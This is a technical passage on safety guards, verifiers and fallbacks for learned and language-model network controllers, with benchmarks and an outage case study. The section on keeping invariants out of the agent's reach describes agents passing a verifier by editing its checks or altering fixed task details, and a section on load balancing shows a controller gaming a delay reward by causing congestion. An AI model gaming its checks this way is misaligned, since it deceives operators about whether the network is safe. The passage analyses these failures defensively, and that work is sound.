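A guard's slowest checks matter more than its average, because the controller has to wait for every check. On a campus network of 1,646 devices, Li and colleagues measured how long a verifier takes to update its model after one change to an access rule. With the older structure, most updates took less than 50 milliseconds, but 1 per cent took 300 to 2,000 milliseconds. With the new one, every update took less than 150 milliseconds. A delay of that length is acceptable for access rules, but far too slow for a 10-millisecond radio loop.

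### Changes that bypass the guard

A single central controller makes it fairly easy to satisfy premise 1 of the guarantee, that every change passes through the guard. But Khurshid and colleagues describe two situations in which VeriFlow cannot, or might not, stop a change.

A link failure changes where packets go without any proposed change to check. Khurshid and colleagues removed each of the 381 links that carried packets, one at a time, and 254 of these failures affected more than 1,000 classes of packets each. The check took 1.15 seconds on average and 4.05 seconds at most. Because it runs after the link fails, it cannot prevent the damage.

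The proof by induction can cover link failures if the guard treats them as disturbances and tests every proposal against the worst case. VeriFlow tests proposals only against the current network, so it may accept a rule that becomes a dead end as soon as one link fails. The guard would have to test each proposal against 381 more versions of this network to cover any single link failure, and against another 72,390 to cover any two at once.

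The other situation is a very large update, when VeriFlow may let the rules through and check them while they are in use. Khurshid and colleagues argue that this may be tolerable because VeriFlow can still remove a faulty rule afterwards, the large number of affected classes can trigger an immediate alarm, and such updates were rare in their experiment.

The rarity of large updates is a weak reason to exempt them from the check when the controller is learned. The 99 per cent figure comes from recorded internet routing updates, and a trained model could propose a rule that covers half of all addresses. If the guard lets large updates through, any harmful proposal that is large enough will escape the check, and removing the rule later does not recover the lost packets. A guard meant to work with any controller has to hold each update until the check is complete. In the experiment with routing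 updates, this would have delayed an update by at most 159 milliseconds.

Faster verifiers have since made the exception harder to justify. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested their verifier, *Flash*, on the rules of a large network and found it 9,000 times faster than systems that check updates one by one.

Switches also change their own rules. An OpenFlow rule can have a time limit, after which the switch deletes the rule and notifies the controller. VeriFlow intercepts this message, but by then the rule is already gone. A guard can read the time limit when it approves the rule, so it can allow for the deletion, but it then has to check the network both with and without the rule.

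VeriFlow assumes a complete view of the network, and Khurshid and colleagues left networks with several controllers as an open problem. They built one version as a separate program between the controller and the switches, and a faster version inside the controller software, which they used for their measurements. A learned controller running inside the same software might be able to alter VeriFlow, so the separate program offers better protection, though it is slower.

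### Predicting the rules from a configuration

VeriFlow requires forwarding rules as input. When the proposed change is a configuration edit, those rules do not exist yet, so the guard must predict them before checking them. An edit of a few lines may disconnect half the network, and a long one may leave forwarding unchanged, so the guard cannot use an edit's size to estimate its effect.

The best-known program for this task is Batfish, which Brown, Fogel and Halperin (2023) describe as having grown from a research prototype into an industrial product that analyses networks of thousands of devices within minutes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *S2*, reused Batfish's models of routers in a verifier for even larger networks. The check has four steps:

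1. The verifier translates each manufacturer's configuration files into a common format.
2. It simulates the messages that routers exchange until every router has chosen its routes.
3. It turns these routes into forwarding rules.
4. It sends symbolic packets through the model, each a formula that stands for a whole set of real packets, and tests the invariants.

Only the last step resembles what VeriFlow does. The simulation makes configuration checking much more computationally demanding, since every router may learn a route to every part of the network. S2 spreads the routers over several servers. It also divides the destination addresses into groups and simulates one group at a time, so only some of the routes have to be in memory at once. Addresses whose routes depend on each other have to stay in the same group.

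Wang and colleagues tested S2 on the configurations of a real data centre with more than 16,000 switches from at least five manufacturers. Each switch had about 10,000 lines of configuration, and the routers' tables held about 200 million routes in total. Batfish on its own ran out of memory, while S2 finished in 16 minutes. S2 needed up to two hours for artificial networks with more than 10,000 switches and a billion routes. Wang and colleagues report that Libra, a verifier for installed rules, checks a network of 10,000 switches in less than a minute with 50 servers. The hardware differs, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much time the prediction adds.

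Other verifiers avoid the full simulation. Some turn the configuration into logical constraints and test these directly, which makes it easier to cover all combinations of link failures. According to Wang and colleagues, such verifiers support fewer router features and often handle only hundreds of switches. Modular verifiers divide the network into parts and check each part separately against a description of the routes it exchanges with its neighbours. *CB-VER* (2026) reports tests of this approach on artificial data centres of 20 to 2,000 nodes and on Internet2, a real wide-area network with over 100,000 lines of configuration. The data-centre tests checked that every node can reach a given destination and uses the shortest path to it, that no path goes up, down and up again through the layers of switches, and that false routes from an outside network stay out.

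A configuration check has to predict the rules, so it depends more heavily on premise 3, that the guard predicts the effect of each change correctly. Routers from different manufacturers may interpret the same command differently. Wang and colleagues give the example of a command that removes all private network numbers from a route on some routers, but only those before the first public number on others. A verifier that assumes the wrong behaviour may approve an edit that breaks an invariant. VeriFlow avoids this problem because it reads the rules themselves.

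The choice of check also depends on the time available. A sixteen-minute check is fast enough for an edit that engineers will introduce over an afternoon. It would be too slow for a traffic-engineering controller that computes new splits every five minutes, but such a controller usually issues forwarding rules directly, so the faster kind of check applies.

### A language model and a verifier in a loop

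Language-model agents also propose configuration edits. In Zhang and colleagues' design, when an edit fails its checks, the agent receives the reasons and can revise the edit.

Qi, Yu and Huang (2025) built such a loop in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*. The agent receives a description of the network, a configuration that worked on a similar network, and a list of constraints on addresses, names and connections. It then writes a configuration. The verifier sets up a software copy of the network, loads the configuration and tests it. It returns "pass" or "fail" and reports which connections are up, which routers have recognised their neighbours and which endpoints can reach each other. The agent turns each failure into an instruction for its next attempt. For instance, if two routers have not recognised each other, the instruction is to define them as neighbours with the right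 parameters. The loop ends when a configuration passes or after 20 rounds.

The agent solved 54.0 per cent of 628 test cases within 5 rounds and 88.2 per cent within 20. Without the example from a similar network, it solved 71.8 per cent within 20 rounds. With neither the example nor the structured instructions, and only the verifier's feedback to work from, it solved 53.8 per cent. A typical round took 6.5 seconds, so 20 rounds would take a little over two minutes. These tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably need fewer rounds.

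If no attempt passes, GraphCue outputs the best one along with the final report. This may help an engineer finish the job by hand, but a guard must reject the output because it still violates at least one invariant.

### How often agents get configurations right

In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on emulated networks that run real manufacturers' router software. An agent had up to 20 turns to read configurations, enter commands, run diagnostics, wait, and submit its work. Hidden tests then checked the network's behavior. The benchmark has 480 tasks, each run with eight combinations of model and settings, for a total of 3,840 runs.

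The best agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro without its extended reasoning mode and fully solved 85.2 per cent of the tasks. It passed 96.1 per cent of the individual tests on average, but failed at least one test on about one task in seven. The weakest agent used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run on local hardware, and solved 4.6 per cent of the tasks. Liu and colleagues did not test models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the strongest agents available may well do better.

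Agents also cannot reliably tell whether their own work is correct. Agents using Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, submitted a network that failed the hidden tests in 37 to 40 per cent of runs. The best agent did so in 3.3 per cent of runs, which is still far too high if its changes take effect without an independent check.

One successful run shows why the agent should make its revisions on a copy of the network. The agent had to control the routes to three blocks of addresses. On its fifth turn, it added an adjustment for the third block to an interface that already carried one for the first block. The router accepted the command, but the new adjustment replaced the old one. It also removed the third block from the routing table of the wrong router. The agent found the problem through its diagnostics and corrected it on the tenth turn. In a live network, users would have lost a route in the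 meantime. If the agent works on a copy and the guard checks only the finished edit, such intermediate mistakes do no harm.

Agents do not always recover in this way. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested four agents that could solve basic tasks. On expert-level tasks, the agents sometimes repeated commands that had no effect or destroyed parts of the configuration that already worked. An agent's latest attempt may therefore be worse than an earlier one, so the loop should save any version that has passed.

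### What a passing configuration may still get wrong

A verifier catches only the kinds of errors it tests for. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, used a verifier that checks only whether a configuration has the correct format. One third of GPT-4o's initial outputs had the correct format, and feedback from the verifier fixed 87.5 per cent of the format errors within five rounds. Yet only 76.9 per cent of the verified outputs were fit to deploy. The others had inconsistent addresses, left out some devices or lacked rules to block traffic. A configuration that lacks a blocking rule can still have the correct format, so only a check on forwarding would reveal that it allows traffic that should be blocked.

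Liu and colleagues point out that their benchmark checks for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them. An agent could pass all of these behavioural tests and still leak routes to another network or cut off a destination that the task does not mention. A guard therefore needs invariants that apply to the whole network, whatever the task. For example, if an agent has to connect a new office, the check should also confirm that visitors' laptops still can't reach the payroll server.

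Repeated attempts make a gap in the verifier more dangerous, because the loop stops at the first pass, whether or not that pass is correct. By Ray's formula, a verifier that wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad configurations has about an 18 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20 bad configurations, if its errors are independent. Better error reports can reduce the number of attempts. *Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* presents S2Sim, which derives conditions that a correct version of the configuration would satisfy, finds which of them the faulty version violates, and repairs the errors.

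The proof by induction assumes that the network starts in the safe set, but a faulty network that needs repair starts outside it. A guard that requires every invariant to hold after a change will reject an edit that fixes three faults out of four. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) measures how many broken requirements a repair restores and how many working ones it breaks. These measurements suggest a more suitable rule: the guard could accept a partial repair if it restores at least one requirement and breaks none. The network would then improve with each accepted repair, although it would not be safe until the last fault was fixed.

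Protogeros and colleagues created 231 faulty configurations for networks of 20 to 754 nodes, each with up to eight faults, and used Batfish to judge language models' repairs. The best of nine models completely repaired 25 per cent of the networks. Models often broke something that had worked, and they did worse on larger networks. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that language models should work in a loop with formal verification.

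There is still little evidence for such loops in working networks. Bilal and colleagues surveyed the field and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations.

### Keeping the invariants out of the agent's reach

An agent in a loop with a verifier keeps working until the verifier returns a pass. It can get a pass by correcting the configuration or, if it has access, by changing what the verifier checks, which is often easier. For example, an agent that cannot find a route around a firewall rule could delete the invariant that requires the firewall, and the verifier would then approve the forbidden path.

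This can happen without any intention to deceive. Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes change details that the task has fixed, such as addresses and network numbers. In one run, the task specified link addresses beginning with 192.168, but the agent replaced them with addresses beginning with 10. The resulting configuration was internally consistent and failed only because the hidden tests still expected the original addresses. It would have passed if the agent had been able to update the tests to match.

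Write access to the invariants also undermines the proof, because a controller that can edit them decides for itself which actions are allowed.

It is less clear whether the agent should see the invariants. Reading them helps it write valid proposals and understand why a proposal was refused. However, an agent that knows what the verifier tests may produce a configuration that passes those tests but meets few other requirements. GraphCue gives the agent detailed reports, while NetConfArena hides its tests because it is meant to measure ability. An operator could let the agent see the invariants during revision and then run additional hidden tests on the finished edit.

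Invariants have to change when requirements do. If a new accounting office needs access to the payroll server, the old isolation rule will block the legitimate configuration change that grants it. An agent may draft a new rule, but a person should approve it and enter it through an account that the agent cannot use. The same restriction has to cover the verifier's program and its model of the network, because an agent that can delete a link from the model can hide a loop without changing the invariant that forbids loops.

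## Correcting numerical actions and handling cases where none is allowed

A language-model agent whose edit fails a check can read the reasons and try again. A controller that sets traffic splits or sending rates several times a second usually has no time to retry, but its proposals are numbers, so the guard can correct them itself.

Suppose two paths connect a pair of sites. The upper path may carry at most 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and the lower path at most 4. The sites need 10 Gb/s, and the controller proposes to send 4.5 over the upper path and 5.5 over the lower one. This would overload the lower path by 1.5 Gb/s and leave 3.5 unused on the upper path, so moving 1.5 Gb/s to the upper path would be a good correction. Whether the guard finds it depends on the information it has about the network.

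### Four ways to correct a proposal

The simplest correction is clipping, which replaces any number outside its permitted range with the nearest limit. Clipping keeps the 4.5 and lowers the 5.5 to 4, so the paths carry 8.5 Gb/s in total and the network drops the remaining 1.5. Clipping applies each range separately, so it does not move the traffic removed from one path to the other. Scaling the clipped numbers up to total 10 gives 5.29 and 4.71, which overloads the lower path again.

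Masking suits controllers that choose from a list. Before the controller chooses, the guard removes every option that would break an invariant. If the controller may use only whole numbers of gigabits, it has eleven ways to divide 10 between the paths, and three of them respect both limits: 8 and 2, 7 and 3, and 6 and 4. Suppose it gave "5 and 5" a probability of 0.6, "6 and 4" 0.3 and "7 and 3" 0.1. Masking removes "5 and 5", and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Masking works best with short lists because the guard has to test every option, including those the controller would never pick, and eleven options for each of 100 pairs of sites make 11<sup>100</sup> combinations.

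In *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026) used masking to protect networks of sensors and other small devices. Each switch has a learned controller that can respond to an attack by dropping traffic or quarantining a device. These responses require new forwarding rules, and the central program can process only a limited number of requests at a time. If 40 requests are waiting, 120 more arrive and the program handles 100, 60 are left for the next step. When the backlog passes a threshold, the guard masks the responses that create the most work.

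The threshold is not strictly an invariant, because a group of language models may propose changes to it. Each change must pass stress tests, and if it fails, the old rules stay in force. Over several rounds of changes, the share of test episodes with a catastrophic overload fell from 11.6 to 2.3 per cent. Masking could not be expected to prevent every overload, because it limits only the controllers' actions, and ordinary traffic also generates requests to the central program.

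Projection replaces a proposal with the allowed action nearest to it. If *p* is the proposal, the executed action is

*a*′ = the *a* in *A*(*s*) that minimises ‖*a* − *p*‖,

where ‖*a* − *p*‖ is the distance between the two. In the example, the allowed set contains the splits that respect both limits and add up to 10. If the upper path carries *x*, the lower one carries 10 − *x*, so *x* must lie between 6 and 8. The squared distance from the proposal is (*x* − 4.5)² + (10 − *x* − 5.5)² = 2(*x* − 4.5)², which is smallest at *x* = 6. The guard therefore executes 6 and 4, and the network carries all the traffic.

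To do this, the guard needs the demand and every constraint that links the numbers, as well as the individual limits. It also needs an exact method for finding the nearest allowed action. Finding it is easy for capacities and sums, but can be slow when the action includes yes-or-no choices, such as whether to switch a radio cell off. The nearest allowed action is not always the best one. Projection moves a bad proposal only as far as the edge of the allowed set. Here that fills the lower path completely, so a small error in the assumed capacity would overload it. A split of 7 and 3 would leave 1 Gb/s free on each path.

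A control barrier function, a tool from control theory, limits how quickly the network may approach that edge. Let *b*(*s*) be the spare capacity on a path, which is −*h*(*s*) in the earlier notation. The guard requires that

*b*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *b*(*s<sub>t</sub>*),

where *γ* is a number above 0 and at most 1. With *γ* = 0.5, each step may use up at most half of the spare capacity. Suppose the paths carried 6 and 2 Gb/s before demand rose to 10. Each had 2 to spare and must keep at least 1, so the only allowed split is 7 and 3. Had demand risen to 11, no split would have met the condition, although the paths can carry 12. With *γ* = 1, the condition becomes the ordinary requirement that the next state be safe.

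This kind of guard needs a model of how each action changes the state, and its designer has to choose *b* so that an allowed action will still exist later.

### Turning a shared limit into separate ranges

Clipping works well when the ranges are set in advance so that any combination of values within them is acceptable. *EnvelopeTC* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates setting the ranges from clipping to them, much as Meier and colleagues had proposed for their supervisor. A central controller computes a range for each path or customer every few hundred milliseconds. Learned agents at the network edge adjust rates, priorities and routes every 50 milliseconds, and a small program beside each agent clips the rates to the latest range.

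For each congested link, the central controller sets aside some headroom and a guaranteed minimum for every customer, then divides the rest among the customers in proportion to their weights. On a 10 Gb/s link with 1 Gb/s of headroom and two customers guaranteed 2 Gb/s each, this leaves 5 Gb/s to divide. With equal weights, each customer's range is 2 to 4.5 Gb/s. Any choices the two agents make within these ranges total at most 9 Gb/s, so neither agent needs information about the other's choice. But neither customer can exceed 4.5 Gb/s until the next update, even if the other sends less than expected.

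Jia and colleagues prove that every executed action stays within its range if the agent has received the range and the clipping program runs before each change. They call this a "syntactic guarantee" and note that it does not imply that the whole network obeys its invariants. For example, an agent may be allowed to move a large flow to another path just as another agent moves a flow onto the same link. Agents that shared a congested link reversed each other's routing decisions 4.3 times per second when they acted without coordination, and 0.4 times per second when the central controller settled conflicts.

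Ranges can also go out of date. If an agent has received no update for 500 milliseconds, it stops making new routing changes but continues to adjust rates and priorities within the last valid range. Routing changes are riskier to make on old information because they add load to links the agent does not monitor.

In a test on 1,024 virtual machines, 6.8 per cent of service targets were missed, compared with 18.2 per cent under fixed rate limits. The guarantee does not cover these targets, so the improvement reflects how well the agents chose within the ranges.

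### When a delay reward favours lost traffic

Dinh, Pham and Leguay (2024), in *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking*, trained controllers to minimize mean delay by dividing traffic among paths. They point out that such a controller can improve its score by causing congestion. Rejected traffic adds nothing to the measured delay and leaves more capacity for the rest.

Their queueing model shows how large the effect can be. When *l* packets per millisecond arrive at a link that can carry *c*, the link delays each one by 1/(*c* − *l*) milliseconds, on top of the travel time. At *c* = 10 and *l* = 9, the delay is 1 millisecond. If congestion elsewhere removes four of those nine packets, the delay falls to 0.2 milliseconds. Measured by delay, the link performs five times better, although 44 per cent of its traffic no longer reaches it.

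Dinh and colleagues therefore included the load of the busiest link in the reward, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for delay. Since a penalty cannot rule out overload, they also placed a guard between the controller and the network. The guard searches for the traffic split closest to the controller's proposal that keeps every link within its capacity. It shifts random amounts of traffic away from overloaded paths, tries 450 variants in each of up to 20 rounds, and picks the closest acceptable one. If it finds none, it applies the variant with the lowest peak load, even though that variant still overloads a link.

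Dinh and colleagues call this a control barrier function, but it does not limit how quickly a link fills up, so it is closer to an approximate projection. They acknowledge that the random search can miss an acceptable split. An exact search seems feasible because link loads are sums of known demands multiplied by the chosen shares, and the guard measures distance as a sum of absolute differences. A standard linear-programming solver could therefore find the nearest acceptable split or prove that there is none.

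The experiments used a model of Abilene, an 11-node research network, with traffic running through six tunnels of two paths each. Without the guard, the controllers overloaded links early in training, and the network rejected part of the traffic. With the guard, the network accepted all traffic throughout training. Once trained, the unguarded controllers also kept every link below capacity in the tests, so the guard mattered mainly during training.

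That perfect record comes from a simple simulator in which link loads follow directly from the demand and the split. Dinh and colleagues also tested the guard in a slower simulator that models individual packets and real protocols. The result there was weaker: they report that the guard lowered peak loads during training and that congestion was "hardly seen".

The guard increased the time per decision from about 0.004 seconds to 0.07–0.08 seconds. This makes no difference to a controller that receives new measurements every five minutes. The effect on delay depended on the learning method. One guarded controller came close to the best possible delay, while the other had many peaks in delay when demand was high.

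### Correcting radio allocations

A mobile operator can divide a radio network into slices, which share equipment but serve different needs, such as video, remote control and sensors. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeSlice, an earlier system whose safety layer projects each resource allocation onto the nearest one that meets the latency requirement. A latency requirement is harder to enforce than a link's capacity, because latency depends on how queues and radio conditions develop after the allocation. The layer therefore needs a latency prediction for every allocation it considers, and a wrong prediction can cause it to accept an unsafe allocation or reject a safe one.

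*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents DeRAN, which turns a learned controller into short formulas that engineers can read and adds a two-stage guard that treats these two kinds of limit separately. The first stage applies fixed rules to limits that a formula can express. If the controller gives three slices 50, 40 and 30 per cent of the radio resources, a rule scales these shares down to 41.7, 33.3 and 25 per cent so that they add up to 100.

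DeRAN's second stage deals with throughput and delay. A small neural network estimates the risk of the corrected allocation. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the guard instead executes a stored action from the most similar past situation. DeRAN stores only actions after which service stayed within the operator's tolerances.

Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 phones, where it made a decision every half second. They also removed each stage in turn and measured the average share of users whose service missed its targets:

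| Stages in use | Throughput too low | Delay too high |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Fixed rules only | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Stored actions only | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Neither | 17.6% | 15.8% |

Without a guard, the original learned controller missed the throughput target for 7.4 per cent of users and the delay target for 1.5 per cent. Both stages clearly help. The first guarantees that the shares never exceed the total, but the second offers no such guarantee, because the neural network may underestimate a risk and an action that worked in a similar situation may fail in this one.

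The guard did not reduce performance in this experiment. Missed targets lower the reward, so DeRAN earned 78 per cent of the original controller's reward with both stages and 62 per cent with neither.

### When no action is allowed

Suppose demand between the two sites rises to 13 Gb/s. The paths can carry only 12 Gb/s, so the allowed set is empty and projection has no allowed point to return. Premise 2 of the guarantee, that at least one action is always allowed, is now false. The guard must shed 1 Gb/s of traffic or relax a limit.

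The guard can relax a limit only if the operator chose it. If the links can physically carry 10 and 5 Gb/s and the operator set limits of 8 and 4 Gb/s to keep a fifth of each free, the guard can use some of the reserve. If 8 and 4 Gb/s are the physical capacities, the queues will overflow and the devices will discard packets whatever the guard does. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which requirements the guard may relax and in what order.

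Xia and colleagues built xTRUCE to make this decision in radio networks where several xApps control the same cells. One xApp may ask for higher data rates while another tries to save energy, and language models may run some of them. Each xApp submits targets, such as a minimum rate for a certain user, and marks them as hard or soft, but cannot set power or bandwidth directly. A gateway discards proposals that are malformed, out of date or outside the xApp's authority. xTRUCE then computes an action itself, so even nonsensical targets cannot make it break a rigid limit.

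The limits form three layers:

- **Physical limits** cover the total power of each cell and the division of its spectrum, which cannot add up to more than the whole.
- **Operator rules** include a minimum rate for protected users and caps on how much power, spectrum shares and the set of active cells may change from one step to the next. Only the operator can alter these rules.
- **Targets from the xApps** are the only requirements that xTRUCE may relax.

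The operator also assigns each hard target to a priority class. For every hard target *i*, let *ξ<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0 be the shortfall, the amount by which the result misses the target. The total for class *ℓ* is

*V<sub>ℓ</sub>* = sum over the targets *i* in class *ℓ* of *β<sub>i</sub>* *ξ<sub>i</sub>*²,

where *β<sub>i</sub>* is a weight set by the operator. Among all actions that respect the physical limits and operator rules, xTRUCE first minimises *V*<sub>1</sub>. It then holds *V*<sub>1</sub> at that value while it minimises *V*<sub>2</sub>, and so on through the classes. Squaring the shortfalls spreads them within a class: with equal weights, two users who each miss 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) add 2 to the total, while one user who misses 2 adds 4. Several actions may do equally well at this stage. xTRUCE chooses among them by how well they meet the soft targets and how little they change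 the previous action.

In the two-path example, suppose the 13 Gb/s consists of 9 Gb/s for telephone calls and 4 Gb/s for backups, and calls have the higher priority. The calls receive all 9 Gb/s and the backups receive 3. Without priorities and with equal weights, each would fall short by 0.5 Gb/s, so the calls would receive 8.5 and the backups 3.5.

This calculation may not finish in time. xTRUCE therefore keeps other actions ready and uses the first of the following that is available when the deadline arrives:

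1. the result of the full calculation, if xTRUCE has verified it;
2. at steps when cells may switch on or off, the best verified result of the first stage;
3. the previous action, if it still satisfies the rigid limits in the current state;
4. a baseline action, which keeps the cell configuration and uses the least power that satisfies those limits.

All four satisfy the rigid limits, but only because Xia and colleagues assume that the baseline always does. If the protected users' minimum rates exceed what the radio channel can carry, no baseline can satisfy the limits. The simulations include only networks in which the minimum rates were achievable, so they do not test this case.

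After each step, xTRUCE returns a certificate to the xApps and the operator. It lists how far each hard target fell short and the sensitivity of each limit, meaning how much the result would improve if that limit were slightly looser. A positive sensitivity shows that the limit is restricting the result. The sensitivities are exact when the optimisation problem is convex, as it is in the tested case once the cell configuration is fixed, and only rough indications otherwise. If the calculation timed out, the certificate records that there are no new shortfalls or sensitivities.

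### How xTRUCE performed

In simulations with four cells and 20 users, Xia and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the xApps' proposals and compared three ways of handling them. Executing the most demanding targets directly broke a physical limit in 99 per cent of steps, even without corruption. Clipping and rescaling the same actions removed every physical violation, but left at least one protected user below the guaranteed 2 Mb/s in 65 to 92 per cent of steps, compared with 30 to 86 per cent under direct execution. This is probably because rescaling takes resources from protected users along with everyone else. xTRUCE broke neither kind of limit at any level of corruption.

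Over-the-air tests with one cell and four 5G devices gave the same ranking for physical limits. Among the actions that respected those limits, up to 9.4 per cent of the clipped ones and 24.7 per cent of the direct ones broke the rate guarantee. xTRUCE again had no violations.

The priority order worked as intended, although the benefit was modest. As Xia and colleagues raised the target for ordinary users from 1.5 to 24 Mb/s, the shortfall for protected users stayed close to zero, whereas it reached about 0.1 Mb/s when all targets had equal priority. The ordinary users' shortfall grew to 21.7 Mb/s under the priority order, and equal priority would have reduced it by at most 0.7 Mb/s.

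Xia and colleagues tested the certificates with two language models, giving each an impossible initial target that it could revise over 16 rounds. The initial target was a data rate of 20 Mb/s for ChatGPT-5.6 and an energy cap of 50 watts for Claude Sonnet 5. With certificates, targets stayed unmet in 24 per cent of rounds for ChatGPT-5.6 and 29 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the feedback showed only whether the target had been met, the figures were 79 and 82 per cent, and with no feedback they were 99 and 96 per cent.

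These figures show how quickly the models learned to make achievable requests. They do not measure safety, because the same arbiter protected the network in all three cases. Even with certificates, Claude once set its cap at exactly the previous round's energy use, and normal fluctuation then pushed consumption above the cap.

xTRUCE regularly used its stored actions. The over-the-air system had 100 milliseconds for each decision and usually needed 13.3, but 58 of 540 calculations finished late and another 33 finished without a verified result. In these 91 cases, about one in six of the total, xTRUCE executed a stored action instead. In the largest simulation, with six cells and 30 users, only 71 per cent of steps used the full calculation. The rigid limits held throughout, but the xApps had less influence on the result.

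### The cost of refusal

Suppose the two paths carried 4 Gb/s each before demand rose from 8 to 10, and that the switches store the split as percentages. The possible responses to the proposal of 4.5 and 5.5 have very different results:

| Response | Upper path | Lower path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it and keep the last split | 5 | 5 | Lower path overloaded by 1 |
| Repair it by clipping | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 Gb/s dropped |
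| Repair it by projection | 6 | 4 | All traffic carried, lower path full |
| Fall back to a split by capacity | 6.67 | 3.33 | All traffic carried, both paths 83% full |

Rejection is the simplest response, and it is often right for configuration edits, where the old configuration still works and an engineer or agent can try again. It is less suitable for a fast control loop, because a controller that always gives the same answer to the same measurements may repeat the rejected proposal until the traffic changes. Rejection also fails when permissions expire. For example, a radio node that assigns spectrum for one time slot has no earlier assignment to fall back on unless the guard has stored one.

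Keeping the last action avoids sudden changes, but an action that was safe a minute ago may not be safe now, as the first row shows. xTRUCE therefore checks the previous action against the current limits before reusing it. Repair stays closer to the controller's original action, but it needs a correct model and can produce untested combinations. A fallback is easier to test in advance, but using it loses any performance gain from the learned controller, and frequent switching between the two may disturb traffic.

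On 18 November 2025, software at Cloudflare, whose servers pass traffic between websites and their visitors, handled a refusal badly. According to the company's report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the software uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model reads a file that lists its input features, and a database query produces a new version of this file every few minutes. The software normally used about 60 features and allowed at most 200, so that it could reserve a fixed amount of memory.

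A change to database permissions caused the query to return duplicate entries. The file grew beyond the limit, and Cloudflare's systems distributed it across the network. The check detected the oversized file and returned an error, but the newer version of the proxy software, which handles visitors' requests, could not continue after that error. It crashed, and visitors received error pages. The disruption began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06.

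In this case, the limit held because the software never loaded too many features, and no learned controller made a bad proposal. The damage came from how the software responded to a file that exceeded the limit. If it had kept using the previous file, bot detection would have been a few minutes out of date. Engineers eventually restored service by distributing an earlier, valid file and restarting the proxy software.

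Cloudflare's older proxy software stayed up, but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marks it as automated. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away real visitors. The default score served as a fallback that was safe for the software but not for the people using the websites. The file was also checked late, on machines already serving traffic. A check before distribution could have stopped it while every machine still had a working copy. Cloudflare said afterwards that it would check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, and review how its proxy software handles errors.

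### Counting proposals and executed actions separately

With a perfect guard, the rate of executed violations is always zero, so an operator can't use it to judge the controller. The operator also needs to know how often the controller proposes violations, which shows how much the network depends on the guard.

*FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages radio slices with a learned controller for each of three groups of traffic. A controller can leave the settings alone, raise or lower its group's resources by 10 per cent, switch the scheduling method, or change both the resources and the method. A guard prohibits cutting resources in risky states, which are those where the forecast of service quality is low or a separate risk score is high.

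Eftekhari and colleagues recorded 150,000 decisions in simulations based on real mobile traffic. In risky states, 16.79 per cent of proposed actions were prohibited, but no executed actions were. The guard replaced 22.61 per cent of all proposals, because it also overrides permitted ones when another action scores clearly better. The share it replaced ranged from 13 to 38 per cent across the ten training runs, although the rate of executed violations was zero in every run.

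The difference matters if the guard is imperfect. Suppose a guard misses one bad proposal in a thousand. By Ray's formula, its chance of letting at least one through in 1,000 risky decisions is 15.5 per cent if 16.79 per cent of the proposals are bad, but about 1 per cent if 1 per cent are bad. Operators can also use a rising rate of proposed violations as a sign that traffic has changed or that the controller is getting worse, while the executed rate still looks perfect.

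The rate at which a guarded controller proposes prohibited actions can differ from the rate at which it would execute them without the guard. When Eftekhari and colleagues ran the same trained controllers unguarded, 6.67 per cent of the actions executed in risky states were prohibited, compared with 16.79 per cent of those proposed in the guarded runs. The guard's corrections change which states come next, so the controllers faced different situations in the two experiments. To learn the effect of removing the guard, an operator has to test the unguarded controller separately in a simulator.

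A controller that keeps learning also needs a record of both the proposed and the corrected action. The training program of Dinh and colleagues stores the corrected action with the reward that followed. The controller learns how well the correction worked but gets no direct signal that its proposal was unacceptable, so it may keep making similar proposals that the guard has to correct.

Eftekhari and colleagues describe their zero rate as compliance with a rule, not as formal safety. The rule applies only when the forecast or the risk score indicates danger, so a wrong forecast can leave a harmful cut unchecked. The simulation also does not make the three groups share a fixed total of radio resources, as they would have to in a real cell. There, three increases that are each permitted could together exceed the total.

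They also tested a fixed rule with no learned parts, which raises resources when the forecast or the risk score crosses a threshold. Starting from risky states, service recovered within ten steps in 65.5 per cent of cases with the unguarded controllers, 80.9 per cent when the guard only blocked prohibited cuts, 90.6 per cent with the full system, and 97.6 per cent with the fixed rule. The rule's thresholds match those in the simulator's equations, so the rule may do less well in a real network. Still, the result is a good reason to measure a fallback on its own before assuming that every refusal reduces performance.

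## States that are safe now but cannot be recovered

Premise 2 of the guarantee requires that at least one action be allowed in every safe state the network reaches. In the earlier example, the premise failed because demand rose to 13 Gb/s on paths that could carry only 12. A guard can also make it fail by approving a proposal that satisfies every invariant now but makes a later breach unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compare this to a car heading for a cliff. The car is on the road until the last moment, but it has to slow down long before then.

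Forwarding rules rarely cause this problem. A loop-free set of rules stays loop-free as long as no link fails, so the guard can always leave the rules as they are. But an agent's edit could block the connection the guard uses to manage a router. Users' traffic would still flow and satisfy every invariant, but if a link failed later, the guard could not install a repair on that router. Adding an invariant requiring the management connection to stay open would prevent this.

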